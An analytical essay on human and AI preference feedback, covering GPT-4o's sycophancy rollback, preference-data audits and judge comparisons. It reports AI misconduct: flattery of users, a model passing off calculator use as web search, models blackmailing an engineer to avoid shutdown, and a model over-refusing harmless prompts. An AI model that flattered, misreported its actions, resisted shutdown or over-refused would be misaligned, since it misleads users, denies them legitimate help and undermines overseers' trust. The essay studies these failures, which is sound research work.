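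He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. That complicates the case for learning from users' corrections. Users know when a command they ran has failed, but they are badly placed to judge whether praise for their own business plan is deserved.

This account is a reconstruction, because OpenAI has not published the reward weights or the ratings, or compared the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The company says only that the changes "may have played a part". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists thumbs data among the signals it was already using to teach its models, so the new element may have been how the update used the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew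 on a *New York Times* investigation with more than 40 current and former employees, report that people inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

### Why the release checks passed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing a model. Its offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Neither of these tested for sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

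The third check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. OpenAI compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it.

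The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same approval that the new training signal had rewarded. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model flatter them more, and the model then scores better in the A/B test because of it. An AI judge has the same weakness when it scores a model trained on the judge's own labels, but here the bias shared by the training and the test came from people.

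For the last check, experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. But if the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about sycophancy, which is harder to excuse than overriding a vague sense that something was off.

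OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite a few people's misgivings. It has since called this the wrong decision. Lambert has some sympathy, because odd behaviour in new models is common and hard to pin down, and researchers tend to trust what they can measure.

Sycophancy was already a known problem in 2025. The Model Spec told OpenAI's models to avoid it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Like the missing chloride, it was known about but not checked for. It is less certain that a test would have stopped the release. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, says that the company should have had a test but questions what it would have shown. OpenAI would still have needed a threshold for judging the score, and if it had based that threshold on the previous version of GPT-4o, it would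 have been comparing the update with a model that was already too flattering.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in science, mathematics and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was in full use for only about three days, so it can't explain most of these cases, which occurred throughout the spring and summer.

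In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

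By August, OpenAI had begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But if the training score and the tests relied on the same definition of sycophancy, flattery outside that definition could have persisted through training without the tests detecting it.

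Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios under an ordinary system prompt. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%. But on the 110 scenarios in which the user deserved some validation, the same instruction raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. These are rates on test scenarios, not in everyday use, but they suggest that bluntly suppressing flattery also removes warranted encouragement. A test for flattery alone would show only the improvement and miss this loss.

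There is less evidence that this kind of bad behaviour would now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, and reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. But OpenAI introduced the blocking evaluations as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a model that was merely too agreeable.

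### When human feedback is the harmful part

If OpenAI's explanation is right, adding more human data made GPT-4o worse. So a developer who finds that AI labels lack a preference present in human labels has to ask whether it is worth restoring. Audits of public preference data have found other preferences that developers wouldn't want.

This case does not show that AI feedback would have been safer, because OpenAI did not replace people with an AI judge in this update. The company also has not said where its primary reward signal came from. If it came from paid raters' choices, one kind of human feedback crowded out another, and the important difference was between raters following instructions and users rating answers about themselves.

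People's preferences may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks covered factual questions on which the user pushes back, matters of opinion, and personal advice. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

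The result weakens the common claim that flattery starts with preference training. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because none of the three models learned from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Imitation can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training, because other assistants now write many of the example answers and may have learned to flatter from ratings.

### What informal testing noticed

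The testers' unease was OpenAI's only warning before the launch that didn't come from its numbers. The testers may have been better able to notice the problem because they spent a long time with the model. A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or preference label applies to a single answer, where a compliment may seem kind. By the tenth compliment, the reader knows that the model praises everything, but labels on separate answers don't capture this, whether they come from a person or an AI. In *FIGS*, likewise, 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

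OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier problem that followed the same course. The company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. One "little goblin" could be charming, but after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. No evaluation had caught this. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

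The cause took longer to find. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The mentions had also spread to answers without that personality, and the training data for GPT-5.5 contained many more of them. That model had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

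In the goblin case, nobody had named the feature in advance, but someone's passing impression suggested what to count. The count showed where the goblins were concentrated, and comparing rewards revealed the source. Using vague impressions to guide an investigation may be more realistic than letting testers veto a release because of them. We know about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o because the launch went badly, and OpenAI has not reported how often its testers have felt uneasy about models that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about most new models, their unease is a poor reason to cancel a release, though it may still be a good reason to look closer.

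OpenAI has since tried to automate some of this open-ended looking. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a check that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Other software then searches the new answers for misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has listed. OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Used before release, the method would have exposed "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

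The method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. It also simulates only one answer at a time, so it could miss flattery that a new model builds up over several turns. Its search for new problems covered only misaligned behaviour. OpenAI identified only one new example in that traffic, calculator hacking, although ChatGPT was mentioning goblins increasingly often during the same months.

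## An audit that describes what preference data contains

OpenAI could count goblins only because a researcher had already noticed a few. An audit of preference data would be more useful if it could find such features before anyone had thought of them. Movva and colleagues have built one that partly does this. Their method looks for regular differences between the two responses in each pair, names those differences, and measures which ones tend to appear in the preferred response.

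### From two responses to a named feature

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. An OpenAI model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtracting B's list from A's gives a list that represents how the two responses differ. Much of what they share, such as the topic, cancels out. But a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder makes the list readable. It is a small neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If d is the difference between the two embeddings, the network computes

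z = E·d, then d′ = D·z,

where E and D are tables of weights, and training brings d′ as close to d as possible. Here z has 32 entries, called features, and the network sets all but about four of them to zero for a typical pair. With so few to work with, it does best if each feature represents one kind of difference that recurs across the dataset. The sign shows which response has more of it. For the two answers about the blue sky, a feature for technical vocabulary would be positive, because A names Rayleigh scattering, and would turn negative if A and B changed places.

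GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times, using different pairs each time. To check each description, the smaller GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs and picks the response in each that fits the description better. The best description passes if these choices correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain. Across seven datasets, 160 of 224 features had a description that passed.

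The test is lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, where 1 would be a perfect match. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading the pairs themselves. Models both propose and check the descriptions, so a distinction that GPT-5 and its smaller version tend to miss may never be described. The 64 features without an adequate description are still recurring differences, and a developer can read the pairs behind them.

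The method uses the raters' choices only in the last step, a regression for each feature:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is now the value of that one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature goes with winning. Without ℓ, any feature common in long answers would look popular. To make β easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert it into the difference between A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature and when B does. A result of −31 points for refusals therefore means that a refusing answer wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%.

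### What seven datasets reward

The seven datasets include votes from Arena, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, PRISM and Community Alignment. The others are pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right. These are some of the features they found:

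| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
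| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal reply | −34 | 42% |

Arena's voters disliked refusals, while Anthropic's raters preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Arena and Reddit, and less likely in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such datasets, and opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model unpredictably. "Human feedback" is evidently not a single standard for measuring an AI judge, because the result would depend on which people, prompts and responses the developer chose.

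Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one model had rightly refused a toxic request while the other had often complied. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. To test whether this affected training, they trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained the model again. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics, instruction-following or the benchmark's other skills.

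This experiment is better evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the labels and measured the effect. But a score of 46.2% is still poor, and they tested only a reward model, not an assistant trained with it. Reversing the labels also changed Arena's chatbot rankings. On its rating scale, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

The regressions show only correlations. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability was associated with a 34-point penalty, yet three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. The response pairs suggest an explanation other than politics. One user asked what to wear to a formal event, and the rejected answer opened by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Raters probably disliked the irrelevance. Because training needs only a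 correlation, a reward model could still learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

An average can also hide a minority. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to prose overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose. They could estimate this because the dataset records which rater gave each label. Cultural or spiritual reflections lost a response 25 points on average, but preferences about them varied with the rater's politics.

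Finding and naming the features requires no labels, so a developer can check how the candidate responses differ before paying anyone to compare them. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Those in Community Alignment, which used negatively correlated sampling, differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

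### How much the features leave unexplained

Movva and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the features predict raters' choices. AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the rater chose A than in a random pair where the rater chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the full text and a simpler linear model on the embeddings.

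| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

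The average of 67% is respectable for about four active features per pair, but results vary widely between datasets. In Anthropic's data, the features don't describe 70% of what a reward model can learn about the raters' choices, so a developer who finds nothing worrying in that dataset's feature list should take little reassurance from it.

On average, about two-thirds of the shortfall was already present in the linear model that used the whole embedding, so adding more features to the autoencoder wouldn't recover most of it. The embeddings probably miss correctness, because two database commands that differ only by a missing condition would have almost the same embedding. They probably also miss whatever carries a trait in subliminal learning.

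The raters' own explanations also indicate what is missing. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a judge model found that 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. The rate was 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones, so the active features capture some of the raters' reasons. About four in ten explanations matched no active feature, partly because many explanations were brief or vague.

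The reward model's accuracy isn't an upper limit on how well choices can be predicted, either. On Community Alignment it predicted 68.6% of unseen choices, and a larger version predicted 68.7%. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 comparisons by people who had talked to two anonymous models, reports that prediction "hits a wall at 66%". The remaining choices may reflect carelessness, personal taste, or something that people notice and current models don't detect, but we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

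### A list of traits written in advance

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took a more direct approach. They drew up a list of 40 traits from earlier research and online discussion, including "is more polite", "uses more emojis" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect". For each pair and trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the response that shows the trait more, or marks both or neither. The method then compares these picks with the raters' choices:

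strength = (2a − 1) × r,

where r is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one response, and a is how often the raters chose that response. Structured formatting, for instance, distinguished the responses in 71% of Arena pairs, and voters chose the more structured one 62% of the time, which gives a strength of 0.17.

Arena's voters rewarded formatting most, followed by length (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). PRISM's raters also liked long answers, but they preferred politer and more formal ones. The result for factual correctness is not very reliable. When two of the researchers checked Gemini on 101 pairs, it agreed with them about which response showed a trait 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for correctness.

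Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick: an experimental one that competed on Arena in spring 2025 and the one Meta released. On almost every prompt, the Arena version's response was longer (strength 0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). Voters reward length and formatting only mildly. Meta's training data isn't public, but we'd expect this pattern if a developer optimised hard for a mild preference.

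Multiplying by r pushes rare traits down the list. In 70 of 10,000 Arena pairs, Gemini judged one response more offensive, and voters chose that response 87% of the time, but the trait's strength is 0.005. Refusals score −0.05, which looks negligible beside formatting, but when only one response refused, the refusal won about one time in eight. Findeis and colleagues defend the weighting, arguing that most users want to know about widespread traits, and their software also reports a and r separately. Someone looking for a missing signal should read those columns first.

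A fixed list can also leave out what matters most. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with how they rated AI responses. Length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest association with the ratings. Together, five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the ratings as the text measures for the seven attributes it covered. *Feedback Forensics* lists flattery, citing OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, but has no item about goblins.

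The software can also propose new traits, using a method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) in which a language model reads pairs and suggests principles that might explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared that method with their own, using the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers on Arena. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method. Some of the older method's features added information that theirs lacked, so a developer could reasonably use both.

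Neither approach can detect a preference about a trait if the candidate responses never differ in it, because the subtraction leaves nothing for the autoencoder to find and Gemini can't use the trait to choose between the responses.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Researchers have used both approaches to compare human and AI labels directly. Findeis and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each of which had labels from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. These five traits showed the largest differences in strength:

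| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

None of the 40 traits differed by more than 0.08 between any two sets of labels, which is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo shared people's broad tastes, at least on those traits. Its preferences were somewhat stronger than people's, and the experts' were the weakest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI follows simpler rules, which a list of traits can capture more fully.

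Human carelessness doesn't explain the difference well. Random mistakes would weaken every preference by the same proportion, but the non-experts' preference for length was 97% as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's, while their preference for formal language was only about 74% as strong. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have had an additional preference for formal language. Part of the difference could also come from Gemini, if it and GPT-4 Turbo classify language as formal in similar ways.

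In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) adapted the autoencoder method to newer judges. They took 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in each pair. The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time. The researchers trained one autoencoder on all the pairs, and 18 of its 32 features received descriptions that passed their check.

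Some of the differences were familiar. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests, and GPT-5.1 chose responses by OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. Other differences had not been listed beforehand. All three judges favoured responses that stressed concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people tended to favour those that stressed flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Judges and people both marked down responses that framed a situation as a chance for personal growth rather than in terms of emotion and empathy, but the judges marked them down by at least seven points more.

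These are the best candidates so far for a missing signal that nobody had named. If the correlations reflect what raters responded to, switching to any of the three judges would replace mild pressure towards flexible advice with pressure towards concrete advice. Wedgwood and colleagues compared labels but didn't train assistants on them, so whether a trained model would noticeably change is unknown.

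They also tested GPT-5.1 on Reddit threads about legal and academic questions, where it agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 tended to reject legal advice that pointed to outside resources or urged people to sue, and it favoured longer, more formal academic advice than Reddit users did. The low agreement could reflect real differences in preferences, but it could also come from an error that swapped the preferred and rejected comments, which would turn an ordinary 70% into 30%. The Reddit results need checking before anyone relies on them.

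The autoencoder's features explained less about the AI judges than Movva and colleagues' features had about people. They predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while a neural network trained on the same embeddings reached 0.81 to 0.84, so the features captured 35% to 47% of the network's gain over guessing. The comparison with the earlier 67% is rough, because Wedgwood and colleagues pooled three datasets and used a different model as the benchmark. Their network could also combine a response with its prompt, for example by scoring a refusal higher only when the request is harmful. When they tried to describe the network's internal features, at most 6 of 32 received a description that passed. More than half of what was predictable about the judges' preferences therefore remained undescribed.

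## What a compositional audit of feedback would need

Before replacing human raters, a developer needs a list of the features those raters reward. It also needs to know where the data came from, what the list leaves out, and whether a model trained on AI labels behaves differently from one trained on human labels. An audit that answered these questions would have seven parts. Researchers have tried most of them separately, but nobody appears to have combined them.

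| Part of the audit | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|
| Record who or what made each prompt, response and label | In detail, for a small set of safety labels |
| Check which preferences the responses can reveal | On seven public datasets |
| Compare human and AI labels on one reference set, feature by feature | Several times, on public data |
| Test for signal that no named feature explains | On doctors and college advisers, but apparently not on preference labels |
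| Train matched models on each kind of label and test them far from the training cases | Matched training and distant testing, but in separate experiments |
| Repeat the audit when the judge, its prompt or the rubric changes | No published routine, though one experiment shows the need |
| Report problems after release | Occasional accounts by companies |

### Recording where each label came from

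The record has to cover the prompts, the responses and the labels. For each pair, it would give the version and instructions of any model that wrote the prompt or a response. It would also give either an anonymous identifier for the human rater or the version, prompt and rubric of the AI judge. Finally, it would log who or what later filtered, merged or reversed the labels.

Such a record would make some errors much easier to find. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

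*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) shows how detailed a record can be. Llama 3.3 70B fills in a form instead of choosing between two responses. The form records the topic of the prompt and the answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is mainly a refusal. Eight written rules turn the form into one of five verdicts on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response wins. For example, if the user wants a method on a sensitive topic and the response refuses, the verdict is "justified refusal", which ranks above "harmful compliance". Anyone who has the stored forms can recompute the label without running the model again.

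A label that anyone can recompute may still be wrong. If Llama misclassifies a history question as a request for instructions, the rules will produce the same wrong label every time. A model trained on 465 pairs labelled this way refused about 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones.

The record should also include failures. Llama returned an unusable form for 8 of 200 prompts, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm. A developer who dropped the failures without logging them would lose training data on that subject and might never notice.

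### Checking that the responses differ enough

Movva and colleagues' method can show how candidate responses differ before anyone pays for labels. But when they compared preferences across datasets, they left out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, which avoids unreliable estimates but hides rare preferences.

A developer can also start with a list of the features it cares about, have a model mark which response in each pair shows more of each feature, and count the pairs where the responses differ on that feature. In a reference set of 10,000 pairs, a feature that differs in 0.2% of them gives only 20 useful comparisons. If the count is too low, the developer needs more varied responses before it adds raters.

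### Comparing human and AI labels feature by feature

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* starts from a small human-labelled sample and a larger AI-labelled one, which is what most developers would have. For an audit, the AI judge must also label the human-labelled sample. Otherwise, a difference between the prompts in the two samples could be mistaken for a difference between human and AI preferences.

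Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, express the comparison as an equation:

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x measures a feature of the response, such as its length, and the matching γ is the extra weight the judge gives that feature compared with people. If every γ is zero, the judge has the same preferences as people and differs only in how strongly it expresses them, which β measures. Nobody can observe the human score directly, so the researchers rearranged the equation and estimated the weights from people's recorded choices.

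They applied this to six judges, including GPT-4.1, starting from 47 features and merging those that overlapped. On 5,000 prompts from Arena, three differences between the judges and people remained after a correction for testing many features at once. All six judges gave less weight than people did to length and to creative, engaging writing, and more weight to bold text.

The result for length is surprising, because Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long responses slightly more than people did. But they used a different dataset and looked at each trait by itself, while the equation above holds the other features constant. An audit should report the results of both calculations, since a developer who saw only one might correct the judge in the wrong direction.

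Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates may be misleading if the list omits a feature that matters. They found no significant differences between people and judges on technical prompts alone, but splitting the data left them fewer pairs, so they could have missed real differences.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose that in 2% of pairs, both responses are correct, but one explains something in plain words and the other uses technical terms. People choose the plain one 90% of the time, and the judge chooses it 50% of the time. On these pairs, two people agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while the judge agrees with a person 50% of the time. If the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other on all other pairs, its overall agreement rate is 0.64 points lower than theirs (2% of 32 points).

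To detect that gap, a developer could measure agreement between two people on one sample of pairs and agreement between a person and the judge on another. A standard approximation for the number of pairs needed in each sample is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The terms in square brackets measure how much each rate varies by chance. A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real difference to pass that test 80% of the time. If people agree with one another on 75% of pairs and with the judge on 74.36%, n comes to about 72,000.

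A developer who already suspects that plain wording matters can do far better by comparing how often people and the judge choose the plain response. If those rates are 90% and 50%, the same formula gives about 17 relevant pairs per sample. Since 2% of pairs are relevant, the developer would need to screen about 850 to find 17.

The formula assumes that chance variation in each rate follows a bell curve. This is accurate for 72,000 pairs but rough for 17, where we would expect fewer than two people to choose the technical response. An exact test would need about 25 relevant pairs per sample, which would mean screening 1,250 pairs to find them. Testing 32 features at once, with a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, would double the original requirement of 17 pairs to about 34.

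If two people and the judge all label the same pairs, rather than separate samples, about 49,000 pairs are enough to detect the gap in overall agreement. That is still a very large reference set for detecting one preference, and the result wouldn't show which preference it was. Both calculations also assume that the labels are independent, so the set would have to be larger if a few raters each labelled thousands of pairs.

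### Testing for something nobody has named

A developer who has never thought of plain wording can't pick out the relevant 2%. It can still test whether people respond to anything that the judge and the list of features both miss, by trying to predict the human labels in two ways. The simpler prediction uses only the judge's label and the named features:

P(person chooses A) = σ(a + b·j + c·f),

where j is the judge's preference for A, f is the set of named features, and σ is the logistic function from the reward model's formula. The fuller prediction adds a term d·t, where t is the score of a model that has read the prompt and both responses in full and has learned from other human labels. The developer fits both versions on part of the reference set and compares them on pairs that neither has seen. If adding the text improves the prediction, people are responding to something that neither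 the judge's label nor the feature list captures.

In the example, the simpler version does no better than chance on the relevant 2% of pairs, while the fuller one, if it has learned the preference, is right on 90% of them. This raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points, a gain that is easier to detect than the gap in agreement because the two versions make the same prediction on most other pairs. Detecting it would take about 1,200 held-out pairs if the versions differed only on relevant pairs, but about 12,000 if they disagreed on 10% of all pairs, mostly for unrelated reasons. The text model also needs enough human labels to learn the preference, which may be the harder requirement.

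Similar tests exist outside AI feedback. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether emergency doctors' admission decisions use information that a standard risk score lacks. If a doctor's decision helps predict the outcome even after accounting for the recorded facts, the doctor probably noticed something the record left out. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) suggests running this kind of test before automating a task. It groups cases that no algorithm in a given class can tell apart, then checks whether human judgment still predicts the outcome within each group. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the idea to college advisers, whose actions might reflect knowledge about a student that administrative data don't contain.

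Those tests use an outcome that is independent of the expert's opinion, such as what later happened to the student. Preference data has no such outcome, because the human label is what is being predicted. A positive result would therefore show that people respond to something unnamed, whether from good judgment or a weakness for flattery. Reading the pairs on which the two predictions differ most should help distinguish these explanations.

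Random mistakes by raters make real preferences harder to find. If raters click the wrong button one time in ten, a 90% preference looks like 82%, the fuller version's advantage on the relevant pairs shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the test needs over 50% more pairs. Random mistakes don't produce a false positive, because no model can predict them on new pairs. Consistent mistakes are worse because a model can learn them. Raters might habitually choose whichever response comes first, for example, so the order should be random.

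Coarse labels from the judge can cause a false positive. A judge whose preferences match people's exactly, but which reports only A or B, gives the same label to a close call and an obvious win. The text of the responses helps to tell these apart, so it improves the predicted probabilities even though the judge has missed nothing. Using the judge's own probabilities, averaged over both orders of the responses, removes most of this problem. The text may also improve the prediction only because the audit measured a named feature badly.

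Uniform responses can hide a preference, since the test can't detect one between plain and technical answers if no pair contains both. The test will also miss the preference if the text model can't recognise the difference. A negative result is therefore reassuring only about differences that the pairs contain and the text model can recognise.

Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. came close to this test when they measured how much their named features left unexplained. But neither used the judge's label to help predict the human one, so their results can't show how much of the unexplained human preference a judge already shares.

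### Training matched models and testing them elsewhere

A difference between human and AI labels matters only if it changes the trained model. To check whether it does, a developer would train copies of one model on the same prompts and responses, some with human labels and the others with AI labels. Lee and colleagues did this at Google in 2023, but they tested the models only on the kinds of task they had trained them for.

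Experiments at Anthropic suggest that such tests can mislead. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which AI models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated scenarios like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits.

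The team then tried a dataset in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of this data gave the same improvement on the original test, and the resulting model also did best overall on the separate assessment of misbehaviour. The original test alone would not have shown any difference between the two datasets.

These experiments show why matched models need tests that don't resemble their training data. If a model trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels both handle familiar prompts, a difference between them may appear only on unfamiliar ones. The experiments didn't compare human labels with AI labels, so they don't show which are better.

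Kutasov and colleagues also describe a real gap in training data. The vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat in which the model used no tools. They now think this was largely why the model misbehaved in dilemmas where it acted through tools such as email. Selecting good transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse than using a prompted judge, probably because the preference model wasn't well calibrated for such situations.

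As a check, the team added descriptions of tools that were no help with the task to some of the chat prompts used in safety training. The model then improved on the dilemmas slightly but significantly faster. This is indirect evidence, since a remedy can work even if we don't know what caused the problem. But counting how many training prompts involved tools would have taken little effort and exposed the gap before anyone saw a model attempt blackmail.

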